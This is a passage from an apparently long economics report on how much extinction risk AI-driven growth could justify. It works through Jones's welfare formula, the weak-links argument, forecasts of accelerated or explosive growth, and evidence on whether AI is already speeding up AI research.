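Weak links also matter less if tasks are easier to substitute for one another. GATE, a model built by the forecasting group Epoch AI, uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in this model accelerates massively within five years, and that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent this. But the standard version predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Epoch AI has since added optional features that slow the predicted growth, including one for investors' uncertainty.

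Weak links seem a better argument about timing than about where the economy ends up. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the working-paper version of the journal article, Jones (2026) warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because damaging a single link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do little for growth and still help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

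### Forecasts for the next 15 years

The most detailed recent scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. Korinek and colleagues ask how much cognitive work AI will do by 2030, how widely firms will use it and how much it will save on each task. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

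The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, but it reports a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply something close to the middle, "substantial" scenario.

Moll and Imas published their reply to forecasts of very fast growth, also in September 2026. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30% or more. An Anthropic researcher advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, whose baseline is 4–5%, consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, because they expect AI to affect GDP with long and unpredictable lags. They also note that Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

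The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI will do people's work across the economy. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek, identified as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, similarly says that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is. Current data do little to settle this disagreement, since Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

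Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic scenarios, took leave from Stanford and became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy. However, the company contacted him after the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article was in proof, and the March draft with Tonetti is even older. The weak-links argument also implies much slower growth than Amodei expects.

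These forecasts are too short to show whether faster growth would last. Moll and Imas explicitly do not consider what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100. The Anthropic scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they cover only cognitive work, not advances in robotics.

### The risk that faster growth justifies

Jones calculates the risk cutoff for a successful AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% immediately and permanently. Jones deliberately chose a generous rate. In models where growth depends on an expanding research workforce, the number of researchers would have to grow at least five times as fast as it does now to sustain 10% growth.

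When γ is above 1 and today's consumption equals 1, welfare on a path with constant growth g is

W = ū / r − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1) × g)].

As before, the second term is the shortfall from the ceiling on utility. At γ = 2, growth of 10% reduces it from 25 to 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so welfare rises from 325 to 341.7, and

δ* = 1 − 325 / 341.7 = 4.9%.

At γ = 3, AI raises welfare from 316.7 to 322.7, which gives a cutoff of 1.9%. With log utility, welfare is 350 without AI and 300 + 0.10 / 0.02² = 550 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 350 / 550 = 36%. Jones's table has 35% because it approximates log utility.

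At γ = 2, the planner values the permanent move to 10% growth exactly as much as an immediate tripling of consumption followed by ordinary growth. At γ = 3, the equivalent one-time gain is slightly less than a doubling, and with log utility it is a 55-fold jump.

The value of making faster growth permanent differs just as sharply between γ = 2 and log utility. As the previous section showed, ten years of 10% growth followed by a return to 2% adds 11.65 to welfare at γ = 2. Permanent 10% growth adds 16.7, so the ten-year boom provides 70% of the benefit. With log utility, the boom provides only 18%, and nearly three-quarters of the gain from permanent growth arrives more than 50 years after adoption, far later than any forecast described above extends. A planner with log utility who accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction is therefore relying on growth in the distant future.

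The next table applies the same method to other growth rates. The cutoffs are this report's own calculations, except those in the 10% row at γ = 2 and γ = 3. Each row assumes that the growth rate changes only once, on the day of adoption, which most of the named sources do not predict.

| Growth with AI | Source of the rate | Cutoff at γ = 3 | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff with log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
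| 2.5% | Jones and Tonetti, slower simulation, for 2075 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 5% | Moll and Imas, top of their baseline | 1.3% | 3.2% | 18% |
| 10% | Jones | 1.9% | 4.9% | 36% |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, for 2030 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 48% |
| 30% | Growiec and Prettner, top of their range | 2.3% | 6.3% | 67% |

Assuming 15% growth instead of 5% changes the acceptable risk by only 2.4 percentage points at γ = 2, but by 30 points with log utility. Economists who disagree about growth could therefore agree fairly closely about risk if they agree that γ is 2 or more. The rates in the table are not Growiec and Prettner's own risk tolerances, which are based on a different value of life.

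A delay before growth speeds up lowers all of these cutoffs. Suppose society faces the extinction risk at adoption, but weak links hold growth at 2% for 25 years before it rises to 10%. The cutoff then falls from 4.9% to 1.9% at γ = 2, and from 36% to 26% with log utility. With a 50-year delay, the cutoffs are 0.7% at γ = 2 and 17% with log utility. The effect is stronger at γ = 2 because the additional consumption goes to people whom ordinary growth has already made much richer.

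Capital-driven growth may also require people to consume less at first. In the earlier illustration, reaching 10% growth meant saving 37.5% of output instead of 20%. If output did not rise at once, consumption would start 22% lower, which would reduce the cutoff from 4.9% to 4.2% at γ = 2 and from 36% to 35% with log utility. Jones's formula also assumes that everyone consumes the average amount. If wages collapsed and machine owners received nearly all income, most people would reach that average only through redistribution or by owning machines themselves.

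The acceptable risk also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI. Jones's journal article suggests that growth has stayed near 2% only because a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has arrived each time the gains from the previous one were running out. AI may be the next such technology. If growth would slow to 1% without AI and stay at 2% with it, the data would show no acceleration. The planner would still accept an extinction risk of up to 2.6% at γ = 2, and 7.1% with log utility, to avoid the slowdown.

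## The view that growth becomes explosive

Growth becomes explosive if its rate keeps rising. In a growth acceleration, by contrast, the rate rises once and then stays at its new level. Economists who take the possibility of explosive growth seriously mostly point to automated research, because better AI could do more research, which could produce still better AI.

### How a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date

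Let A be the level of technology, with today's level set to 1, and suppose that

dA/dt = g₀ × A^(1+ε).

The growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, is g₀ × A^ε. It starts at g₀. As technology advances, it stays constant if ε is zero, falls if ε is negative and rises if ε is positive.

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow A^(−ε) instead of A. Its rate of change is −ε × A^(−ε−1) × dA/dt, which simplifies to −ε × g₀. This is a constant, so A^(−ε) falls in a straight line from its starting value of 1:

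A^(−ε) = 1 − ε × g₀ × t.

A becomes infinite when A^(−ε) reaches zero, at

T = 1 / (ε × g₀).

If ε is 1 and growth starts at 5% a year, T is 1 / 0.05 = 20 years. Technology doubles in the first ten years, again in the next five, and again in the next two and a half. Growth reaches 10% after ten years, 20% after 15 and 100% after 19. With a smaller positive ε, the singularity still occurs, but later. At ε = 0.1, T is 200 years.

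A curve of this shape can fit the past well and still fail as a forecast. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to world population figures covering one to two thousand years, and that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date, which has now passed.

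### Two types of explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Only Type II is a singularity in the sense used here.

A Type I explosion can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving, even at its ordinary pace. In the earlier example, machines build more machines, and output grows by 10% a year when people save 37.5% of it. If the machines also become 2% more productive each year, growth starts at 12% a year and reaches 27% a year after 35 years.

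A Type II explosion depends on the returns to research. In the standard model that Trammell and Korinek use, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

A^(−β) × (research input)^λ.

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much additional research input helps. If machines do the research, research input rises in proportion to A, because the number of machines grows with output and output grows with technology. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so ε = λ − β. Automating research alone therefore leads to a singularity only if λ is larger than β.

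Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of the ratio λ/β, which has to be above 1:

| Field of research | Estimate of λ/β | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 1/3 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Whole economy, allowing for a decline in researchers' average ability | About 3/5 | Ekerdt and Wu |
| AI software | Above 1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Semiconductors | About 5 | Bloom and colleagues |

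The estimates for the whole economy imply that automated research would not cause explosive growth by itself, while those for software and chips imply that it could. The estimate for chips is probably too high, because it assumes that the industry gained nothing from research done elsewhere.

The requirement is much weaker if machines also produce the goods. Better technology then raises output, some of the output becomes new machines, and some of those machines do research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth is hyperbolic in this case if λ/β plus the exponent on capital is greater than 1. With λ/β at 0.32, the exponent on capital must be above 0.68. With full automation and the 5% land share used earlier, it would be 0.95, well above this threshold. Scarce land kept growth constant in the previous section only because technology there advanced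 at a fixed pace, however much output was available to pay for research.

A singularity may not require full automation. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, automating half the tasks in production and half in research is enough. (The published proof of the general result contains an error, which Jones has marked on a copy of the chapter. Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT later produced another.) But the example assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If tasks complement one another more strongly than this, the weak links described earlier prevent an explosion until machines can do every task.

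Aghion and colleagues raise two further objections that apply even to complete automation. Good ideas may be running out, and greater intelligence would not add to the supply. Some essential activities may also be impossible to improve much. Power plants, for example, have made only modest gains in efficiency and face limits set by thermodynamics. An AI could therefore become extraordinarily intelligent without making output infinite.

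### How likely explosive growth is

Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" more loosely, to mean growth of more than 30% a year. They give three arguments for it, but only the increasing returns described above lead to a singularity.

Their second argument is that the number of digital workers could grow very quickly. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that saved about 20% of its output could add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year, even with no further technological progress. This would be a growth acceleration. Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would produce a burst of very fast growth. If the burst were temporary, the result would be a level jump.

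Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine counterarguments and find none decisive. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, but it would probably require lasting cooperation between countries with strong incentives to defect. Shortages of land or energy could also slow growth, but people who make this argument rarely calculate how soon the shortages would matter. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in this estimate, because it applies models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

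If a successful AI has only a 50% chance of bringing an immediate singularity, and otherwise leaves growth unchanged, the acceptable extinction risk falls considerably. At γ = 2, the planner would accept a risk of 3.7%, exactly as much as for a certain doubling of consumption. The 3.7% figure is this report's calculation from Jones's formula.

### Feedback from automated AI research

Recent work has focused on the possibility that AI research speeds up first and the rest of the economy follows. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Either effect can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive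 growth*, growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own: about 50% for AI that improves AI software, 65% for AI that improves chip technology and 80% for AI that increases chip production. The software loop is the least certain, but it could be the fastest because it does not require new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, fully automated AI research could produce much more capable systems within months, even without more computing power.

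The supply of automated researchers could be large from the start. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has been doubling every ten months.

Li and colleagues illustrate how quickly such a loop could run. They use Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39. If AI software initially improves by 15.4% a month, a rate that would double its quality every four and a half months, the formula gives 1 / (0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months, until that quality becomes infinite. Li and colleagues do not present this as a forecast. The result is also about software quality, not consumption, and Chan and colleagues interpret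 the infinity as the point where their model stops being valid.

Data could create a similar loop. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that improves by learning from data the economy generates. In this model, more data and more capital are together enough to make output infinite, though neither is enough alone, because more capital produces more data, which makes capital more productive.

All these loops take time, which may rule out a true singularity. Ord argues that models of automated research have neglected this "generation time", and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Li and colleagues prove a version of this result. If an improvement in AI begins to speed up research only after a fixed delay, however short, their model never reaches infinity at a finite date, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each round brings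 a finite improvement. The delay turns the Type II explosion into a Type I explosion, though the two might look much the same to anyone living through them.

It may also be difficult to divide research among millions of AI workers. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argues that progress could depend on how well these workers can split up a problem, coordinate and combine their results. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers there are.

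### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The evidence from late 2026 shows that AI is doing much more of the work, but not how much faster research has become. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September that its research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August. OpenAI also reported that staff ran more experiments and delegated complex tasks more often. But it also had more computing power, and people still had to direct the work.

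METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Trammell and Korinek cite its earlier finding that this length doubled about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A feedback loop would produce faster doubling, but larger investments in computing power could too.

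The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes a report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

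None of these figures measures ε. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one when computing power and staff stay the same.

### Signs of a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for evidence in the wider economy. He models an economy that uses labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth keeps rising. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. This is a Type I explosion, since growth is finite at every date. For practical purposes, Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth passes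 20% a year.

The model implies several changes that should be visible in advance, and Nordhaus checked for six of them in US data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of the tests every month. The table compares Nordhaus's results with those in the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* for July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
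|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

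Even the two positive results suggested that a singularity was far away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. On the trend at the time, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. A separate test of consumer spending was negative, because people were spending a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest.

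Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of a transformation, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", though the evidence was slightly stronger than in the tracker's previous version, when interest rates were still neutral.

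The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before generative AI. The lab compares current figures with a range centred on 2010 levels, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just because an old trend has continued.

Economic data might also give little warning. If AI research speeds up before AI has automated much other work, capabilities could advance very rapidly while productivity and capital's share of income barely change. Trammell and Korinek therefore argue that ordinary-looking data cannot rule out an imminent explosion. Their argument is reasonable, but it also means the data cannot support the prediction until the explosion is under way.

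### The risk that a singularity justifies

Jones calculates the risk cutoff for an immediate singularity. At γ = 2, utility jumps to its ceiling of 7 and stays there. Welfare is then 7 / 0.02 = 350, compared with 325 without AI, so

δ* = 1 − 325 / 350 = 7.1%.

At γ = 3, welfare rises from 316.7 to 325, which gives a cutoff of 2.6%. These figures are low because utility has a ceiling, as the next section explains. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption brings infinite welfare. The ratio W₀ / W_AI is then zero, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that many economists assume a γ above 1.

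A singularity would probably take some time to arrive. The cutoffs in the rest of this section were calculated for this report with Jones's formula and the baseline calibration.

Suppose first that consumption grows by 2% a year until year T and then becomes infinite. At γ = 2, the singularity removes whatever shortfall from the ceiling would have remained after that date, which is 25 × e^(−0.04T). With a wait of ten years, the gain is 16.8, and

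δ* = 16.8 / 341.8 = 4.9%.

The cutoff falls to 3.3% with a wait of 20 years and to 1.0% with a wait of 50. With log utility, the length of the wait makes no difference. The planner would accept a 99% risk of extinction today for a singularity a thousand years from now, because an infinite benefit is still infinite after heavy discounting.

If consumption follows the 20-year path from the start of this section, on which growth starts at 5%, the shortfall in year t at γ = 2 is 1 − t/20, which falls steadily to zero. After discounting, these shortfalls add up to 8.8, so welfare is 341.2 and the cutoff is 4.8%. This is slightly below the 4.9% the planner would accept for permanent growth of 10%. Steady 10% growth makes people richer than the singularity path does for most of the 20 years, and by the time the singularity arrives, additional consumption is worth very little to them.

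With log utility, a Type I explosion can justify as much risk as a singularity. If growth starts at 2% a year and the growth rate itself doubles every 35 years, consumption is finite at every date, but utility eventually grows as fast as the 2% discount rate reduces its value. Total discounted welfare is therefore infinite, and the planner again accepts any risk short of certainty. At γ = 2, the planner accepts a risk of only 1.5% for the same growth path.

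Infinite welfare also makes the choice depend on tiny probabilities. If a successful AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a singularity, a planner with log utility would still accept almost any risk to adopt it. But a society that declines this AI might reach a singularity later by a safer route. If there is any chance of that, expected welfare without this AI is infinite too, and the formula no longer gives an answer.

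### If infinite consumption is physically impossible

One objection is that nobody can consume an infinite amount in a finite world. Nordhaus replies that production can use less energy and material as technology improves. ENIAC, an early computer, needed about 55 watts for each calculation per second, while a modern desktop performs 10 trillion calculations per second on 75 watts. This is a good reason to expect that the limits are far away, especially for computing, but it does not show that there are none. Food, housing and transport have also improved much less than computing.

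Removing infinity does not settle the matter, because a finite limit could still be enormous. Suppose that consumption jumps at once to a million times today's level and stays there. With log utility, a year of life is then worth 6 + log(1,000,000) = 19.8, so welfare is 19.8 / 0.02 = 991. The cutoff is

δ* = 1 − 350 / 991 = 65%.

If consumption can grow to at most a thousand times today's level, the cutoff is 46%. At γ = 2, by contrast, a thousandfold increase brings utility to 6.999, and the cutoff is 7.13%, compared with 7.14% without a limit. Even a limit of a hundred times today's consumption would lower it only to 7.0%.

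The following table adds limits to the 20-year path. Consumption follows the path until it reaches the limit and then stops growing.

| Path of consumption with AI | Cutoff at γ = 3 | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff with log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite at once | 2.6% | 7.1% | Any risk short of certainty |
| Infinite after ten years of ordinary growth | 1.4% | 4.9% | Any risk short of certainty |
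| Infinite after the 20-year path | 1.6% | 4.8% | Any risk short of certainty |
| A million times today's level, at once | 2.6% | 7.1% | 65% |
| A million times today's level, after the 20-year path | 1.6% | 4.8% | 55% |
| A thousand times today's level, at once | 2.6% | 7.1% | 46% |
| A thousand times today's level, after the 20-year path | 1.6% | 4.7% | 36% |

The physical objection therefore matters a great deal with log utility but hardly at all when γ is 2 or 3. With log utility, a planner would accept a 90% risk only if consumption could immediately reach about 10^28 times today's level. For a 99% risk, it would have to reach about 10^301 times today's level, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. On the more modest path in the last row, the cutoff is 36%, the same as for permanent growth of 10%.

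## Why unlimited growth is worth little when utility has a ceiling

At γ = 2, an immediate singularity justifies an extinction risk of 7.1%, while doubling consumption justifies 3.7%. Infinite consumption adds so little because a person with today's average consumption already has a utility of 6, and the ceiling is 7. A year of infinite consumption is therefore worth as much as 14 months of life at today's average.

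The gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of today's utility, is the headroom. Under CRRA utility, the gap is 1 / (γ − 1) when today's consumption equals 1, so

headroom = 1 / [(γ − 1) × v].

When v is 6, the headroom is one-sixth (17%) at γ = 2 and one-twelfth (8%) at γ = 3. Log utility has no ceiling, so its headroom is infinite.

### The two parts of Jones's formula

Jones derives a formula for the risk that an immediate singularity justifies when γ is above 1:

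δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × v] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × g₀ / r],

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI.

The first factor comes from the headroom. Suppose consumption would never grow without AI. Declining AI then gives a utility of 6 every year, and a successful singularity gives 7. The planner is indifferent when (1 − δ) × 7 = 6, so the cutoff is 1/7, or 14.3%. This is the same gap of 1, measured as a share of the ceiling instead of today's utility, because a planner who adopts AI risks losing a future in which every year is worth 7.

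The second factor allows for ordinary growth, which would close much of the gap without AI. If consumption stayed at today's level for ever, the discounted shortfall from the ceiling would total 50 at γ = 2. With growth of 2% a year it totals only 25. The singularity can take credit for the remaining half, so the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%. If ordinary growth were 4%, the cutoff would fall to 4.8%. (Unless a sentence names another source, the numbers in this section are this report's own arithmetic, using the baseline calibration.)

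Greater curvature lowers both factors. Raising γ from 2 to 3 brings the ceiling closer and makes ordinary growth close the gap faster, so the factors fall to 1/13 and 1/3. Their product gives a cutoff of 2.6%, just over a third of the cutoff at γ = 2.

According to a summary of one of Jones's lectures by Markus' Academy (2025), an online series run from Princeton, a higher value of life or faster ordinary growth lowers the cutoff, and a higher discount rate raises it.

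How much utility people can still gain also depends on how rich they already are. At γ = 2, a society with half of today's average American consumption would accept a 14.3% risk for a singularity, and one with twice today's average would accept 3.6%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones similarly suggests that poorer countries may be more willing to gamble on AI. Ordinary growth doubles consumption in 35 years, so a society facing this choice in 2061 would accept half the risk it would accept now.

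### A distant ceiling makes little difference

A planner can accept a very high risk of extinction even when utility has a ceiling, if the ceiling is far above today's utility. At γ = 1.01, which Jones uses in place of log utility, the ceiling is 106, nearly 18 times today's utility. The two factors in the formula are 94% and 99%, so the planner accepts a 93% risk of extinction for an immediate singularity.

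The next table covers values of γ from 1.01 to 3. The fourth column gives the multiple of today's consumption that would raise utility halfway from its current level to the ceiling.

| γ | Ceiling | Headroom | Consumption that closes half the gap | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 1,667% | About 10^30 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.1 | 16 | 167% | About 1,000 | 26% | 57% |
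| 1.25 | 10 | 67% | 16 | 17% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 33% | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 17% | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8% | 1.4 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 1.01, the ceiling has almost no effect on utility at any level of consumption that people could plausibly reach. If consumption immediately rose to a million times today's level and stayed there, the planner would accept a risk of 63%, compared with 65% under log utility. At γ = 2, doubling consumption takes people halfway from today's utility to the ceiling.

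The cutoffs fall steadily as γ rises, with a sudden drop at γ = 1 only if the benefit is infinite. Small differences in curvature can therefore matter a great deal. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, where a singularity justifies a 17% extinction risk, more than twice the figure for γ = 2.

### The benefits side by side

The table below lists the cutoffs for four benefits. The jumps, the singularity and the change in the growth rate all happen on the day of adoption.

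| Benefit of a successful AI | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles once | 9% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Consumption rises tenfold once | 25% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth rises from 2% to 10% for good | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Immediate singularity | Any risk short of certainty | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With log utility, the extinction risk worth accepting ranges from 9% to nearly 100%, depending on how the benefit is modelled. At γ = 2 the range spans 3.4 percentage points, and at γ = 3 it spans less than one point.

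The ranking of the benefits also changes with γ. With log utility, permanent 10% growth is worth much more than a tenfold jump, because it eventually makes people far more than ten times richer. At γ = 2 the tenfold jump is worth more, because it arrives at once and closes nine-tenths of the gap to the ceiling. At γ = 3 even an immediate doubling is worth very slightly more than permanent 10% growth. When utility has a nearby ceiling, the planner cares more about how soon people become a few times richer than about how rich they eventually become.

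Permanent growth of 10% a year provides two-thirds of the singularity's benefit at γ = 2 and 73% at γ = 3. The rest is lost to waiting, since consumption growing at 10% takes 23 years to rise tenfold. Jones therefore overstated the similarity when telling SIEPR that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity".

The direction of the result follows from assuming a ceiling on utility, but its size has to be calculated. Without the numbers, it would be hard to guess that a doubling provides half the benefit of infinite consumption at γ = 2, that ordinary growth would provide half of that benefit anyway, or that a ceiling at γ = 1.01 barely reduces the risk the planner will accept. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a discussion thread about the paper, argues instead that people who see little value in enormously wonderful futures will naturally not risk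 much to reach them, and that putting numbers on this adds nothing.

A cutoff of 7.1% is also small only compared with what a singularity seems to promise. In a world of 8 billion people, a 7.1% chance of extinction means about 570 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

### Which one-time jump is worth as much as faster growth

We can also compare the benefits by finding the immediate jump in consumption, by a factor of λ, that the planner would value as highly as a permanent rise in growth.

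With log utility, a jump adds log λ to utility in every year, which is worth log λ / r in total. Raising growth from g₀ to g adds (g − g₀) × t to utility in year t, which is worth (g − g₀) / r². Setting the two equal gives

log λ = (g − g₀) / r.

For 10% growth, this is 0.08 / 0.02 = 4, so λ is e⁴, or about 55.

When γ is above 1, it is easier to work with the shortfall from the ceiling. A jump divides the shortfall by λ^(γ−1). Faster growth reduces it from 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1) × g₀)] to the same expression with g in place of g₀. The two benefits are equal when

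λ^(γ−1) = [r + (γ − 1) × g] / [r + (γ − 1) × g₀].

At γ = 2, the right-hand side is 0.12 / 0.04 = 3, so the equivalent jump is threefold. At γ = 3, it is 0.22 / 0.06 = 3.67, which equals λ², so the equivalent jump λ is about 1.9-fold.

| Permanent growth with AI | Equivalent jump with log utility | At γ = 2 | At γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 55-fold | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
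| 30% | 1.2-million-fold | 8-fold | 3.2-fold |

The differences reflect how far ahead the planner effectively looks. A planner with log utility values 10% growth as much as an immediate and permanent gain that makes people 55 times richer than they would otherwise have been, which is the gain that growth would produce after 50 years. At γ = 2, the equivalent gain makes people three times richer, which takes 14 years of growth, and at γ = 3 it makes them 1.9 times richer, which takes eight.

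This matters for forecasts in which the benefits come late. In slides from February 2026, Jones summarizes his simulations with Tonetti by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". For decades, simulated incomes look as if they had made only a small one-time jump, and they rise far above their old trend only later. At γ = 2, those later gains barely affect how much extinction risk the planner accepts. Even if consumption became infinite in 2100 and stayed so, the planner would accept a risk of only 0.4% today.

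### What a more patient planner would accept

The baseline discount rate, r = 2%, gives little weight to the distant future. Some philosophers argue that future people should count as much as present ones, which would bring r close to zero. The next table shows how the cutoffs change as r falls, assuming AI does not change how long people live.

| Effective discount rate (r) | Doubling, log utility | 10% growth, log utility | Doubling, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | Singularity, γ = 2 |
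|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 20% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| 2% | 9.0% | 36% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 50% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 62% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 75% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Approaching zero | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With log utility, a more patient planner accepts less risk for a one-time doubling of consumption but more risk for permanently faster growth. The doubling adds the same 0.69 to utility every year, while ordinary growth makes each future year more valuable, so a planner who gives more weight to the future has more to lose. With permanent 10% growth, the benefit also grows over time. In the distant future, utility rises five times as fast with AI as without it, so a very patient planner would accept a one-in-five chance of survival. As patience increases, the highest acceptable extinction risk approaches 1 − g₀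 / g, where g₀ is the growth rate without AI and g is the rate with it. For a singularity, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, whatever the discount rate.

At γ = 2, ordinary growth and AI both bring people to the same utility ceiling, but AI gets them there sooner. Without discounting, an immediate singularity adds 50 units of utility in total, equivalent to about seven years of life at the ceiling. Because this gain is finite, it would not justify any risk of extinction if humanity would otherwise last forever. The planner would accept a 0.7% risk for a singularity if humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, and a risk of about 1 in 140,000 if it would last a million.

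Jones reports the same pattern. Lowering r to 0.55% reduces his cutoff for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3, but only from 93% to 91% at γ = 1.01. Houlden explains why patience matters much more for faster growth than for a singularity when utility is close to logarithmic. Faster growth helps later generations most, so giving them more weight increases its value, whereas a singularity gives every generation infinite consumption from the start.

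Growiec and Prettner also find that the effect of patience depends on the curvature of utility. With log utility, 10% growth justifies a 13% risk at a discount rate of 5% and a 68% risk at a rate of 0.2%. At γ = 2, the same cut in the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from about 9 in a million to 2 in a million. These figures are far below Jones's because Growiec and Prettner set the value of being alive differently. Only some of their results support their statement that a more patient population would tolerate more risk.

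They also try γ = 0.7, at which extra consumption loses value more slowly than under log utility. Welfare can then be infinite without a singularity. With a discount rate of 3%, 10% growth is enough to make welfare infinite, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. With a rate of 0.2%, even ordinary growth makes welfare infinite, so the two options cannot be compared.

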